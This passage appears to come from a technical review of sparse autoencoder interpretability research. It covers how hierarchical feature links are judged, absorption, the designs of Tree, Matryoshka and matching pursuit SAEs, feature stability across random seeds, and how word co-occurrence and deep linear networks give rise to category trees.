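Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on layer 8 of the small language model GPT-2 with English web text. He ran about 65,000 tokens of similar text through it and examined the 3,700 features that were active on more than 0.5% of those tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these features violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 features and 77 million pairs, and there were still no violations.

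This agrees with the theory, but the test is easy to pass because it depends on a maximum, so a single token can be enough. If a narrow feature is active on 650 tokens and the broad feature is also active on 649 of them, the narrow feature will usually pass because of the one exception. The partial absorption in the simulations would pass for the same reason. The result therefore shows that the SAE has no strictly nested pairs among its more active features, but not that those features are mutually exclusive, and near-hierarchies may remain.

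However, the condition can fail when the SAE is used on data unlike its training data. Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers and found 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. Every pair was a strict hierarchy, but not a meaningful one. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 pairs had the same parent, a feature that at layer 8 is active on 6–38% of the tokens at each of the first 40 positions in a text. At layer 6 it was active on every token at those positions, so any feature active only there counted as its child. The SAE also fits distant layers badly, leaving 77% of the variation unexplained at layer 4, compared with 14% at layer 8.

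English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. A feature that responds to French words within English text was active so often on French Wikipedia that a feature for words like "as" was never active without it. In Python code, a feature for stray spaces became the parent of one that, in English, responds to islands and beaches. On the English web text, these children were almost always active without their parents. In one pair from French or German Wikipedia, the parent was off for 2,115 of the child's 2,129 activations.

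Cases like these can mislead analysts who link SAE features by when they are active. Running an SAE on a language or layer it wasn't trained on can make the activations of two unrelated features perfectly nested. Analysts should therefore check whether a proposed link also holds on text like the SAE's training data.

The condition in Dorrell's theory is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet it and still not be optimal. The theory also assumes the best possible activations, but the encoder of a standard SAE is a single layer that often can't compute them. Dorrell only partially searched for violations among larger sets of features, testing each of the 25 features closest to failing against up to 100 others. None failed on English text, 2 failed on code in general, and 3 failed on Python.

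### Flat dictionaries and hierarchical networks

A flat or split SAE dictionary is no evidence against a hierarchy in the network. An SAE may have no "dog" feature, or one with unexplained gaps, even if the network has a general concept of a dog. The theory and the simulations show that a network with separate "dog" and "labrador" directions would lead to a flat dictionary, as would a network that represents each breed separately. For example, the model used the "starts with S" direction on the word "short", even though the SAE's "starts with S" feature did not activate on it.

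Splitting is not good evidence for a hierarchy either. Suppose "red" and "triangle" are independent and perpendicular, and the dictionary has spare features. It can keep both and add a "red triangle" feature, which reduces the sparsity penalty for coding a red triangle from 2 to 1.41. Cao and colleagues call this feature composition. An analyst who compares a small dictionary containing "red" with a large one containing "red triangle" and "red circle" would see a broad feature split into narrower ones. But "triangle" would split into coloured triangles in the same way. Colour and shape form a grid, like wild and domestic canines and felines, and the tree under "red" is only one way to read it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise concludes that the objective can favour splitting when the underlying features have no hierarchy.

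Features can also keep splitting as the dictionary grows, until no inputs are left to separate. When two features with different directions are active on one input, a single feature pointing along their sum can make the same contribution with less total activity. Dorrell shows that with enough features, the best dictionary has at most one active feature per input. In that dictionary, inputs share a feature only if they lie in the same direction from a central point. The number of levels an analyst finds by comparing dictionaries of different sizes therefore depends partly on which sizes they trained.

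### When the narrow features disappear

A sparsity penalty can also remove the lower level of a hierarchy. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies inputs that contain several children of one parent at once, such as an apple, a banana and a pear. Each child's vector is *v* + *αr*ᵢ, where *v* is a "fruit" direction that all the children share and *r*ᵢ is specific to one child. All these directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so *α* measures how distinctive each child is. An input with *k* active children is the sum of their vectors, which contains *k* copies of *v*.

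Their objective adds a fixed charge *λ* for each active feature, however active it is, to the squared reconstruction error. They compare two dictionaries:

1. With one feature for each child, the reconstruction is perfect and *k* features are active, so the total cost is *λk*.
2. With only a "fruit" feature, the reconstruction recovers all *k* copies of *v* but misses the *k* specific parts. Each missing part adds *α*² to the error, so the total cost is *α*²*k* + *λ*.

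The costs are equal when *λk* = *α*²*k* + *λ*, which gives the threshold

*λ* = *α*²*k*/(*k* − 1).

For three active children and *α*² = 0.5, the threshold is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

| Charge per active feature (*λ*) | Cost with three child features | Cost with one parent feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.50 |

Above the threshold, the dictionary with only "fruit" has a lower total loss. The threshold falls from 2*α*² for two active children towards *α*² for many, because one parent feature replaces more child features. With a single active child, the parent feature never gives a lower loss, since it leaves the same number of features active and adds reconstruction error.

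Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but here the broad feature replaces the narrow ones, whereas with "short" a narrow feature took over part of a broad one. They acknowledge the difference and state that their formula doesn't predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues measured. A claim that an SAE "reduces absorption" is therefore unclear unless the kind of absorption is specified.

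To test the threshold, Zhang and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial inputs for each of 30 combinations of family size and *α*². They calculated the loss of both dictionaries on every input and recorded the penalty at which using the parent feature gave the lower loss for at least half the inputs with two or more active children. This penalty was within 5.3% of the predicted value in all 30 cases. The result is limited support for the threshold because the test uses the same two losses as the formula. It mainly confirms that the formula can use the most common number of active children in place of the full range.

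Training real SAEs on the artificial data was a harder test. Top-K SAEs have no penalty *λ*, so Zhang and colleagues varied the number of features allowed to be active. The change from child to parent features came within one step of the prediction in 12 of 16 cases. The other four all involved families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent feature alongside features for the specific parts of the children. The formula doesn't cover such mixtures because it compares only the two pure dictionaries. The difference between a fixed penalty and a Top-K limit also affects their later tests on a real language model.

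The comparison also leaves out a feature dedicated to "apple, banana and pear", which would rebuild that input perfectly with a single active feature. At *λ* = 0.75 its loss would be 0.75, a third of the loss for either dictionary in the table. A family of eight fruits has only 56 possible trios, so a large SAE could have room for all of them. The threshold therefore applies only when the dictionary is too small to store the common combinations, or when the combinations are too rare for the SAE to learn.

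## Judging parent and child links between sparse autoencoder features

An ordinary SAE returns a list of features with no links between them, so an analyst who wants a hierarchy needs a rule for deciding which features are parents of which. The common rules compare when two features are active or measure how closely their dictionary vectors align. Both produce some false links and miss some real ones. Newer SAE designs build the links into training, so they always produce a hierarchy, and the analyst then has to find out whether the network has it too.

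### Reading links from activity and from directions

Activation coverage is the share of a child feature's active tokens on which the parent is active as well:

coverage = (tokens on which both are active) / (tokens on which the child is active).

If "labrador" is active on 200 tokens and "dog" is active on 196 of them, "dog" covers 98% of the "labrador" tokens. The analyst accepts "dog" as the parent of "labrador" if this coverage exceeds a chosen threshold. Coverage depends on direction. If "dog" is active on 10,000 tokens in all, "labrador" covers only 2% of them.

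Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used a graded version to link features from SAEs of increasing size. They measured the cosine similarity between two features' activity on the tokens where the child was active, scaled it by the ratio of the features' highest activations, and accepted links above 0.6. Some features had several parents, so to draw a tree they kept only the strongest link for each child. The tidy branching in their diagrams comes partly from that choice. They warn against treating the diagrams as a complete picture of the model.

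Decoder similarity is the cosine between two features' dictionary vectors. It is quick to compute because it needs no text, but it can't show which feature is the parent, and siblings may be as similar to each other as to their parent.

The two measures can also give opposite answers about the same concepts. In the earlier example, a network represents "dog" and "labrador" by perpendicular directions, and an SAE can either keep them separate or let the "labrador" feature absorb "dog":

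| Dictionary | Coverage of "labrador" by "dog" | Cosine between their vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 100% | 0 |
| "Dog" absorbed on labradors | 0% | 0.71 |

Coverage reveals the link only in the first dictionary, and decoder similarity reveals it only in the second. Real dictionaries contain at least the first kind of case, with high coverage but low similarity. Cao and colleagues measured an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.060 among feature pairs with perfect coverage in a Top-K SAE. An analyst who requires both high coverage and similar vectors would therefore reject most of those pairs, including any real links.

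### Parents that are active too often

If a parent is active on 20% of all tokens and is unrelated to the child, the expected coverage is 20%. That is far below any sensible threshold, but such a parent can still end up with many unrelated children.

One cause is small samples. If a child is active on only three tokens, an unrelated parent that is active on 20% of tokens has a 0.2³ = 0.8% chance of covering all three. Among 10,000 such children, about 80 would pass by chance. If the parent is active on only 0.2% of tokens, the expected number is close to zero.

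More text solves that problem, but a broad parent can still cover many features by chance, because many features respond to particular words. Suppose the parent is active on every occurrence of a fifth of the words in the vocabulary, and each of 10,000 narrow features responds to a single word. About 2,000 of those features will have perfect coverage, however much text the analyst collects. A parent that responds to 0.2% of the words would cover only about 20.

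Dividing coverage by the parent's base rate of activity helps identify parents that have high coverage only because they are active on many tokens. Perfect coverage is 5 times the base rate for a parent active on 20% of tokens, and 500 times the base rate for one active on 0.2%. A stricter control reassigns the parent's activity among words of similar frequency and counts how many children it gains by chance.

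Cao and colleagues found a feature like this in one of their own SAEs. It was active on 20% of the test tokens, its vector pointed nearly along the direction in which the representations vary most, and they found no clear meaning in the tokens that activated it. Yet many narrow features with obvious meanings had perfect coverage with it. Its high activity rate can't fully explain this, because ten independent tokens would all fall within the parent's 20% only once in ten million cases. The SAE's design may have contributed. It prevents a feature from being active without its assigned parent, so any feature that was assigned to this parent during training would automatically have perfect coverage.

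A less common parent can also be given a false child. Another feature responded mainly to words about time, such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". Coverage assigned it three children. Two were more specific time features, but the third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was slightly active on those words, and coverage counts any activity above zero. Raising the cutoff would remove this child, but it could also remove real children if the parent is only weakly active on them, as in partial absorption.

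### A second condition for a link

Cao and colleagues therefore require the parent to help represent the child's concept as well as being active at the right times. They train a linear probe to separate the tokens on which the child is active from all other tokens, and take the probe's direction *c* as the child's true concept. With *d*ₚ and *d*꜀ as the dictionary vectors of the parent and the child, all of length 1, the reconstruction score is

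min(*c* · *d*꜀, *c* · *d*ₚ).

If a labrador is represented by the sum of perpendicular "dog" and "labrador" vectors, *c* has a cosine of 0.71 with each vector, so the score is 0.71. This is the highest possible score for a perpendicular parent and child. If the parent were the time feature, its cosine with *c* would be close to 0, so the score would be too.

In practice, the test uses ranks, and a pair passes if both of its vectors are among the five in the dictionary that best match *c*. In a dictionary of 24,576 features, an unrelated parent would pass by chance about once in 5,000 attempts. The dense feature clearly failed, ranking only in the top 20,000 for its ten best-covered children. The score also revealed the false link between the time feature and its political child.

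The new condition isn't sufficient by itself. For a feature that responds to "Monday", the second-best match was a feature for numerical prefixes, active on tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly", while the time feature came third. Cao and colleagues use this case to argue for keeping coverage as well. Together the two conditions filter out accidental links well, but they also reject any real link that coverage rejects. An absorbed "dog" feature scores 0.71 on reconstruction and 0% on coverage, so its link is rejected even though the network represents both levels.

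### How Tree SAE learns its links

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE fixes the number of levels and the number of features in each level before training. Each feature has one parent at some earlier level, or no parent if it sits directly under an artificial root. A child's activity counts only when its parent is active, which guarantees full coverage. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using the first level alone, then the first two levels, and so on. This pushes parents to represent as much of each input as they can without their children.

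During training, features that have stopped being active are also moved to new parents. The number of children each parent receives is based on its reconstruction error, added up over the tokens on which it is active. If two parents have errors of 900 and 300 and there are four children to distribute, the first receives three and the second receives one, which gives each child a share of 300. The assignment doesn't depend on what the features mean, and each child then learns whatever reduces the error on its new parent's tokens. Parents that are active very often tend to accumulate large errors and therefore many children, which may explain how a meaningless dense feature ends up as the parent of so many meaningful ones.

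Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAEs with two or four levels on layer 5 of GPT-2 small and compared them with Matryoshka, matching pursuit and Top-K SAEs at four sparsity settings. For each SAE, they sampled 100 parents from the more active half of the features and measured how many of the proposed links satisfied the reconstruction condition. Tree SAEs had a substantially lower error rate than the other designs. Within Tree SAEs, the built-in links were slightly more accurate than links inferred from coverage, though some built-in links still failed the condition. Siblings were active together less than 3% of the time, so they weren't copies of one another.

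The comparison favours Tree SAE because its training enforces coverage directly and encourages a high reconstruction score. The result shows that the training works as intended, but an independent measure would be better evidence of whether the links are right. The mathematical argument for the loss is also weaker than it may appear, because it considers only a parent with a single child. In that setting, the loss is lowest when the parent represents the child's concept entirely by itself. In a real dictionary, a parent's other children should discourage this, but the proof doesn't include them.

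### What other designs impose

Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs also add up several reconstruction errors, but they have no built-in links. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the input alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. This penalizes absorption. If "dog" is in the first group and "labrador" is in a later one, switching "dog" off on labradors raises the first group's squared error from 1 to 2, because the group now misses both parts of the representation. Two features in the same group can still merge as before, since the extra error arises only when they are in different groups.

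With an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate for spelling features was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a design that fixes the average number of active features across a batch of tokens. The lower absorption rate came with a small loss of accuracy (70% of the variance explained instead of 72%) and about 50% more training time.

The order of features in a Matryoshka SAE does not by itself establish a hierarchy. Early features contribute to every reconstruction, and Bussmann and colleagues found that they are active more often than later ones. Training would favor putting common features in the early groups even if all the features were unrelated. An analyst still needs coverage or a similar rule to claim that a particular early feature is the parent of a particular late one.

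A matching pursuit SAE instead changes how the encoder chooses features. It selects the feature that best matches the input, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the feature just selected. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tested this design on 20 artificial concepts. Eleven were parents, and three of those had three children each. When siblings were no more than moderately similar, the matching pursuit SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the similarities within them. The Matryoshka SAE also separated the levels, but it gave siblings negative similarities that weren't in the data.

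This test suited matching pursuit because the test's levels were perpendicular by construction. On GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found that matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the representations best but had more splitting and absorption than an ordinary Top-K SAE. This may be because the encoder first selects the vector with the largest dot product. A labrador's representation has a dot product of 1 with the "dog" vector and 1.41 with a merged "labrador" vector. If the dictionary contains the merged vector, the encoder selects it first, which leaves no residual, so "dog" stays inactive.

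*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) bases its design on the theory of Park and colleagues, in which a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a component of its own. Each feature of a main SAE is a parent with its own small SAE, whose 16 or 64 features are the children and share a space of 4 or 8 dimensions. The small SAE runs only when the parent is active, and it keeps only the most active child.

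| Design | What it imposes | What it leaves to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Early features must reconstruct the input without later ones | The meaning of every feature and all links |
| Matching pursuit SAE | Each step explains only what the previous steps left over | The meaning of every feature, all links and the order of selection |
| Hierarchical SAE (Muchane and colleagues) | Two levels, equal numbers of children, one parent per child, one active child per parent | The meaning of parents and children |
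| Tree SAE | The number and size of levels, at most one parent per feature, no active child without its parent | The meaning of features and, through the loss, the number of children per parent |

Muchane and colleagues trained their SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, using Wikipedia text. It reconstructed the representations better than a standard SAE, showed less absorption, and used more similar features for the same sentence in different languages. Their evidence for the hierarchy is mainly a set of examples, such as a "marriage" feature with children for divorce, engagement and marriage, and a "Bay Area" feature with a child for Stanford. The children concern their parents' topics, but these links differ from the "is a kind of" relation in WordNet, since a divorce isn't a kind of marriage and Stanford isn't a kind of Bay Area.

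### Trees from tree-shaped models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with built-in parent and child links will arrange any data into a hierarchy. For example, inputs might combine one of four colours with one of four shapes, chosen independently. A hierarchical SAE limited to one parent per input can reconstruct them perfectly with four colour parents, each with its own "triangle", "square", "circle" and "star" children. It can do equally well with four shape parents, each with its own colour children. The analyst would see a two-level tree in either case, although the data form a grid, and different starting weights could produce different trees.

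If the "triangle" vectors under different colours are nearly identical, the children are probably a separate attribute and not subtypes of their parents. Reconstruction and coverage can't distinguish these cases, because both trees reconstruct the grid perfectly and the design guarantees coverage.

The synthetic tests for Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs used data that contained a tree, so they measured whether each design can recover a hierarchy, but not whether it creates one where none exists. An analyst can check this by training the same design on data without a hierarchy, such as a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance or the representations of an untrained network, and counting how many links pass the same tests. Evidence from outside the SAE, such as a probe for "dog" tested on labradors, is also useful.

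### Features that change with the random seed

If a hierarchy belongs to the network, it should reappear when the SAE is retrained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained Top-K SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and dictionary vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others.

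A link needs both of its features, so it is more fragile than either one. If each feature had an independent 42% chance of reappearing, both ends of a link would reappear 18% of the time, and all three features in a chain such as animal, dog and labrador only 7% of the time. The true figures may be higher, because stability varies greatly between features. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller SAEs and in those with an L1 penalty, so the 30% figure doesn't apply to all SAEs.

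*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average reappearance rate was about 75% under a looser matching rule that compared only dictionary vectors. Stable features were active more than twice as often as unstable ones and accounted for most of the reconstruction. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features but only 11% of stable ones. Explanations of stable features more often described phrases and broader groups of meanings. This suggests that the broad upper levels of a feature tree are likely to be more reproducible than its narrowest branches.

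Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, taken together, cover much the same region of the representation space in every run, so they aren't simply noise. Similarly, two perpendicular vectors in a plane cover the same plane as two others rotated by 45 degrees. One SAE could therefore divide "dog" into large and small breeds while another divides it into working dogs and pets, with both sets of children describing the same part of the network. Different runs would then consistently find variation within "dog" but divide it into different children.

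Dictionary size matters too. According to Bussmann and colleagues, Leask and colleagues (2025) found that when they doubled an SAE's size, only a third of the features in the larger SAE represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely. Leask and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the dictionary vectors of existing ones and found that many features break down into more basic ones. They concluded that SAE features are not a single correct set of parts, or "canonical units". A feature at the bottom of one tree may therefore have parts of its own, and its place at the bottom depends on the chosen dictionary.

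### Features from partly random autoencoders

A feature can have a convincing description even if training has barely shaped it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is how accurately the single most relevant feature identifies a concept, where 0.5 is chance. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

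| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary vectors kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary vectors fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic interpretability scores were also close, at 0.88 for the version kept near its random start and 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual benchmarks don't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features.

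The conclusion is sound for probing and interpretability, but the most successful baseline is less random than it sounds. Its vectors could change during training as long as each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. This leaves a lot of room for learning, because such a vector can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept direction perpendicular to its start, about 29 times the typical value for a random vector in this space. The versions with fully fixed parts did much worse at reconstruction and somewhat worse at editing.

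Their synthetic experiment is harder to dismiss. They built representations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 independent features, some much more common than others. Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the common ones. A Top-K SAE recovered 43%. So an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well even when most of its features match nothing in the data, and links between such features would be meaningless.

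Plausible features can also come from the text itself. As Gerasimov and colleagues note, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights still yield plausible automatic explanations. A feature for "Monday" could therefore be a child of a feature for weekdays because of the text alone, rather than anything the network had learned. An analyst can also count links in partly random SAEs to see how many depend on the SAE's own training.

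### A worked evaluation with held-out families

Zhang and colleagues provide the most careful procedure so far for comparing an SAE dictionary with known families of concepts. Their theory gives the sparsity penalty above which one parent feature gives a lower loss than several child features. It predicts that the parent dominates less in families whose children are more distinctive. They tested this on public Top-K SAEs for Pythia-160M, using WordNet families such as fruit and types of fruit.

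Zhang and colleagues first preregistered a measure, recording it and the result they expected before collecting the data. For each of 50 families, they found the most active SAE feature for every word, then calculated the share of words whose most active feature was the family's most common one. The theory predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between this share and the estimated threshold, but the observed correlation was +0.41.

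Family size explains much of the failure. If every word has a different top feature, the share is still 25% in a family of four and 10% in a family of ten. The estimated threshold is also higher for small families because it includes the factor *K*/(*K* − 1), which is 1.33 for four children and 1.11 for ten. Both quantities therefore tend to be high in small families whatever the SAE has learned. But the original prediction remains unsupported, because correcting for size only moved the correlations close to zero and the test also failed on a larger model.

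They then developed a new measure using the same 50 families. For each family, they estimated a parent direction and a direction for each child from the network's representations, and scored how well each matched the SAE's dictionary vectors. The gap is the parent's score minus the average child's score. The evaluation had four steps:

1. On the 50 discovery families, they chose how to estimate the parent direction at each layer. They used the family's average at layer 6 and its main direction of variation at layer 11.
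2. They fixed these choices, along with the rules for building and filtering families.
3. They applied the procedure unchanged to families with different parent concepts.
4. They repeated the test 500 times with false families, replacing the true children with children from elsewhere in WordNet.

The correlations between the gap and the estimated threshold, controlling for family size, hardly weakened on the new families:

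| Layer | Discovery families | New families | Number of new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 | 75 |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 | 41 |

None of the 500 sets of false families matched either result on the new families, so each result has a p-value of 0.002, the smallest possible with 500 sets. A measure at layer 11 that used the family average failed the same test because it fell within the range for false families, with a p-value of 0.108.

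Zhang and colleagues fixed their measure before looking at new families, so it is unlikely that they selected a lucky result. But the new families came from the same WordNet and SAEs, so the finding may not extend to other models. The false families are also easy to tell from real ones, because their words have little in common. A harder test would swap children between neighbouring families, such as dogs and cats, and match the words for frequency and spelling. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match these properties jointly.

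The correlation is also limited as evidence of hierarchy. With family size held constant, the estimated threshold depends only on how much the children differ from one another, so the correlation means that a shared direction stands out less in the dictionary when a family's members are more varied. This agrees with the theory, but we would also expect it if the SAE represented tight clusters better than loose ones and had no separate features for parents and children.

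Their interventions don't separate the two levels either. Zhang and colleagues added family directions to the network's representations at layer 6 and measured the change in its preference for the correct parent category, in log odds:

| Change to the representation | Median effect |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add a child direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the reversed parent direction | −0.0474 |
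| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Remove the parent direction | −0.0086 |

The reversed and random directions show that the effect depends on the direction, not just on disturbing the network. The effect is small (+0.0523, which raises the odds by about 5%). More importantly, the parent and child directions had exactly the same median effect. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the family's shared region of the space, not to a distinct parent feature. A child direction that contains its parent's direction would also shift the model towards the parent category. To separate the levels, an experimenter could add only the part of the child direction perpendicular to the parent direction, and check whether the model shifts towards that child category without changing its preference for the parent category.

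## Tracing the hierarchy to the training data

Even if a tree passes every test so far, by beating unstructured data, fitting better than other shapes and predicting where held-out words belong, we still don't know why the network has it. The network may have developed the tree because it is useful. Park and colleagues' theory suggests that it lets the model change one level of the hierarchy without disturbing the others. Or the tree may come from the training data. Texts about owls resemble texts about robins more than texts about tulips, so any good summary of the text might arrange the words the same way, even if the categories served no function in it.

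Both explanations can be true, because a network can use structure that it inherits from its training data. But inherited structure should also appear in much simpler models of the same data and should change when the data change, and it does not require any part of the network to be devoted to hierarchy.

### Why strong distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how a very simple network inherits a tree. Their deep linear network multiplies its input by two matrices of weights and does nothing else. The input identifies an item, and the network learns to output the item's properties. Their smallest example has four items and seven properties:

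| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks such a table into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast between items, such as animals against plants, with the properties that go with it. Its singular value *s* measures how much of the table it accounts for. If the weights start out small, the time the network takes to learn a mode is about

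*t* = (*τ*/*s*) ln(*s*/*ε*),

where *τ* depends on the learning rate and *ε* is the mode's small initial strength. A network with only one matrix of weights takes *τ* ln(*s*/*ε*) instead. With *ε* = 0.0001, the table above gives these times:

| Mode | *s* | Two matrices | One matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.8*τ* | 10.2*τ* |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 5.6*τ* | 9.8*τ* |
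| Canary against salmon, and oak against rose | 1.00 | 9.2*τ* | 9.2*τ* |

With two matrices, each one changes faster as the other grows, so a mode's strength compounds at a rate proportional to *s*. The network therefore separates animals from plants well before it separates the canary from the salmon. With one matrix, nothing compounds and the network learns everything at about the same time. Both networks end up with the same outputs. The distinctions therefore come from the data, although the order in which a network learns them depends on its depth.

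In between, the deep network makes a characteristic mistake. When it has learned only the first two modes, its output for "can fly" is 0.5 for both the canary and the salmon. Learning the remaining modes then raises the canary's output to 1 and lowers the salmon's to 0.

A dendrogram of the hidden layer would also change during training. At the intermediate stage, the two animals join at a height of almost 0, as do the two plants, and the pairs join each other at 1.32. At the end of training, the members of each pair join at 1.41 and the pairs join each other at 1.65. The two categories look much more distinct at the intermediate stage than at the end, although the data are the same throughout.

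Saxe and colleagues extend the result to larger trees, using data generated by an artificial process resembling evolution. Every property starts at the root as +1 or −1 and has a small chance of flipping along each branch. They prove that broader distinctions have larger singular values, so a deep linear network learns the tree from the top down. If every branch divides into the same number of smaller ones, the time needed to learn a level grows exponentially with its depth.

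Learning from coarse to fine is not by itself a sign of a tree, because items arranged in a ring can produce the same order. Their modes are waves around the ring, and the longest waves are the strongest. A network learning about the months could therefore separate winter from summer long before it separated December from January. Tree-shaped data also don't always produce this order. Saxe and colleagues show that a middle level can be learned first if its groups have opposite properties rather than merely unrelated ones.

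The theory also assumes that the initial weights are small and that the inputs are unrelated codes, so a canary's code is no more similar to a salmon's than to an oak's. When Saxe and colleagues started two networks from large random weights, both learned the same outputs but arranged the items differently in their hidden layers, so a dendrogram of either would partly reflect its initial weights. A linear network also cannot make a word's meaning depend on its context, as a language model must.

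### The same order in next-word prediction

Language models are trained on text rather than a table of properties, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, use a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data, and 0 otherwise. They subtract each column's average and show that, under simplifying assumptions, a model learns the resulting table's modes in the same way, each in a time proportional to 1/*s*.

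Researchers trained a small two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". After 20 passes through the data, the model distinguished contexts that any animal name could complete from those that any plant name could complete. It learned narrower contexts, such as "lives in water", between passes 40 and 200.

This order might depend on how common the categories are as well as how broad. In another of their experiments, which had no hierarchy, two classes appeared in many contexts and two in only one each. The model separated the common classes by step 13 but still confused the rare ones at step 30. A singular value reflects both breadth and frequency, and "animal" is usually more common than "fish". To isolate the effect of breadth, an experimenter would have to compare broad and narrow categories that occur equally often.

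The proof's assumptions also differ from practice. It assumes squared error, which is not the usual training loss for language models, and at least as many dimensions as words, whereas Gemma-2B has far fewer.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also extract categories from trained models by grouping words by the signs of their coordinates along the strongest directions. One direction gives two groups, two directions give four, and so on. In a set of short contexts from children's stories, adding directions gradually separated verb forms such as the past and present tense. These categories may be real, but their nesting is not evidence of a tree, because each new sign can only divide existing groups. The procedure would return a nested hierarchy for any vectors, including random ones.

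### How co-occurrence produces a tree

Nava and Wyart derive the arrangement of the word vectors in four steps, starting from how often two words appear near each other. They don't need a table of properties or an account of training.

1. They measure how strongly words *i* and *j* are associated by

   *M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / [½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)].

*P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words together, and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. The measure is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and never exceeds 2. They calculated it from English Wikipedia, counting pairs of words up to 16 positions apart and giving closer pairs more weight.

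2. They average *M* over pairs at the same distance in WordNet. The average falls roughly exponentially, following *f*(*d*) = 1.967*e*^(−1.235*d*). For distances of 0 to 4 links, this gives 1.97, 0.57, 0.17, 0.05 and 0.01.

3. They ignore the variation among pairs at the same distance, so that the whole matrix depends only on the tree.

4. They find the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a list of values, one per word, that the matrix multiplies by a single number, the eigenvalue. Word2vec approximately builds its vectors from the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so these are the main directions in which the words differ.

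Their example tree has seven words. "Organism" is at the top, "plant" and "animal" are below it, "flower" and "tree" are under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are under "animal". The value of *f* at distance 0 is *α* = 1.967.

The split between birds and fish is the easiest to check. Give "bird" a value of 1, "fish" −1 and every other word 0. Multiplying by the matrix replaces each word's value with the sum of all the values, weighted by *f* of the distance to each word. Every word other than these two is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so the contributions cancel and its value stays at 0. The new value for "bird" is

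*f*(0) − *f*(2) = *α*(1 − 0.085) ≈ 0.92*α*,

and "fish" gets the opposite value. The list is therefore an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.92*α*. The split between flowers and trees has the same eigenvalue.

For the split at the root, give "plant" a value of 1, "flower" and "tree" 0.87 each, the three animal words the opposite values, and "organism" 0. The contributions at "organism" cancel. At "plant", words on its own side add to the total and words on the animal side subtract from it:

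*f*(0) + 2 × 0.87 × *f*(1) − *f*(2) − 2 × 0.87 × *f*(3) ≈ 1.38*α*.

The same calculation at "flower" gives 0.87 × 1.38*α*, so this list is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1.38*α*. The root split is stronger because the three associated words on each side reinforce one another, while the split between "bird" and "fish" has only one word on each side.

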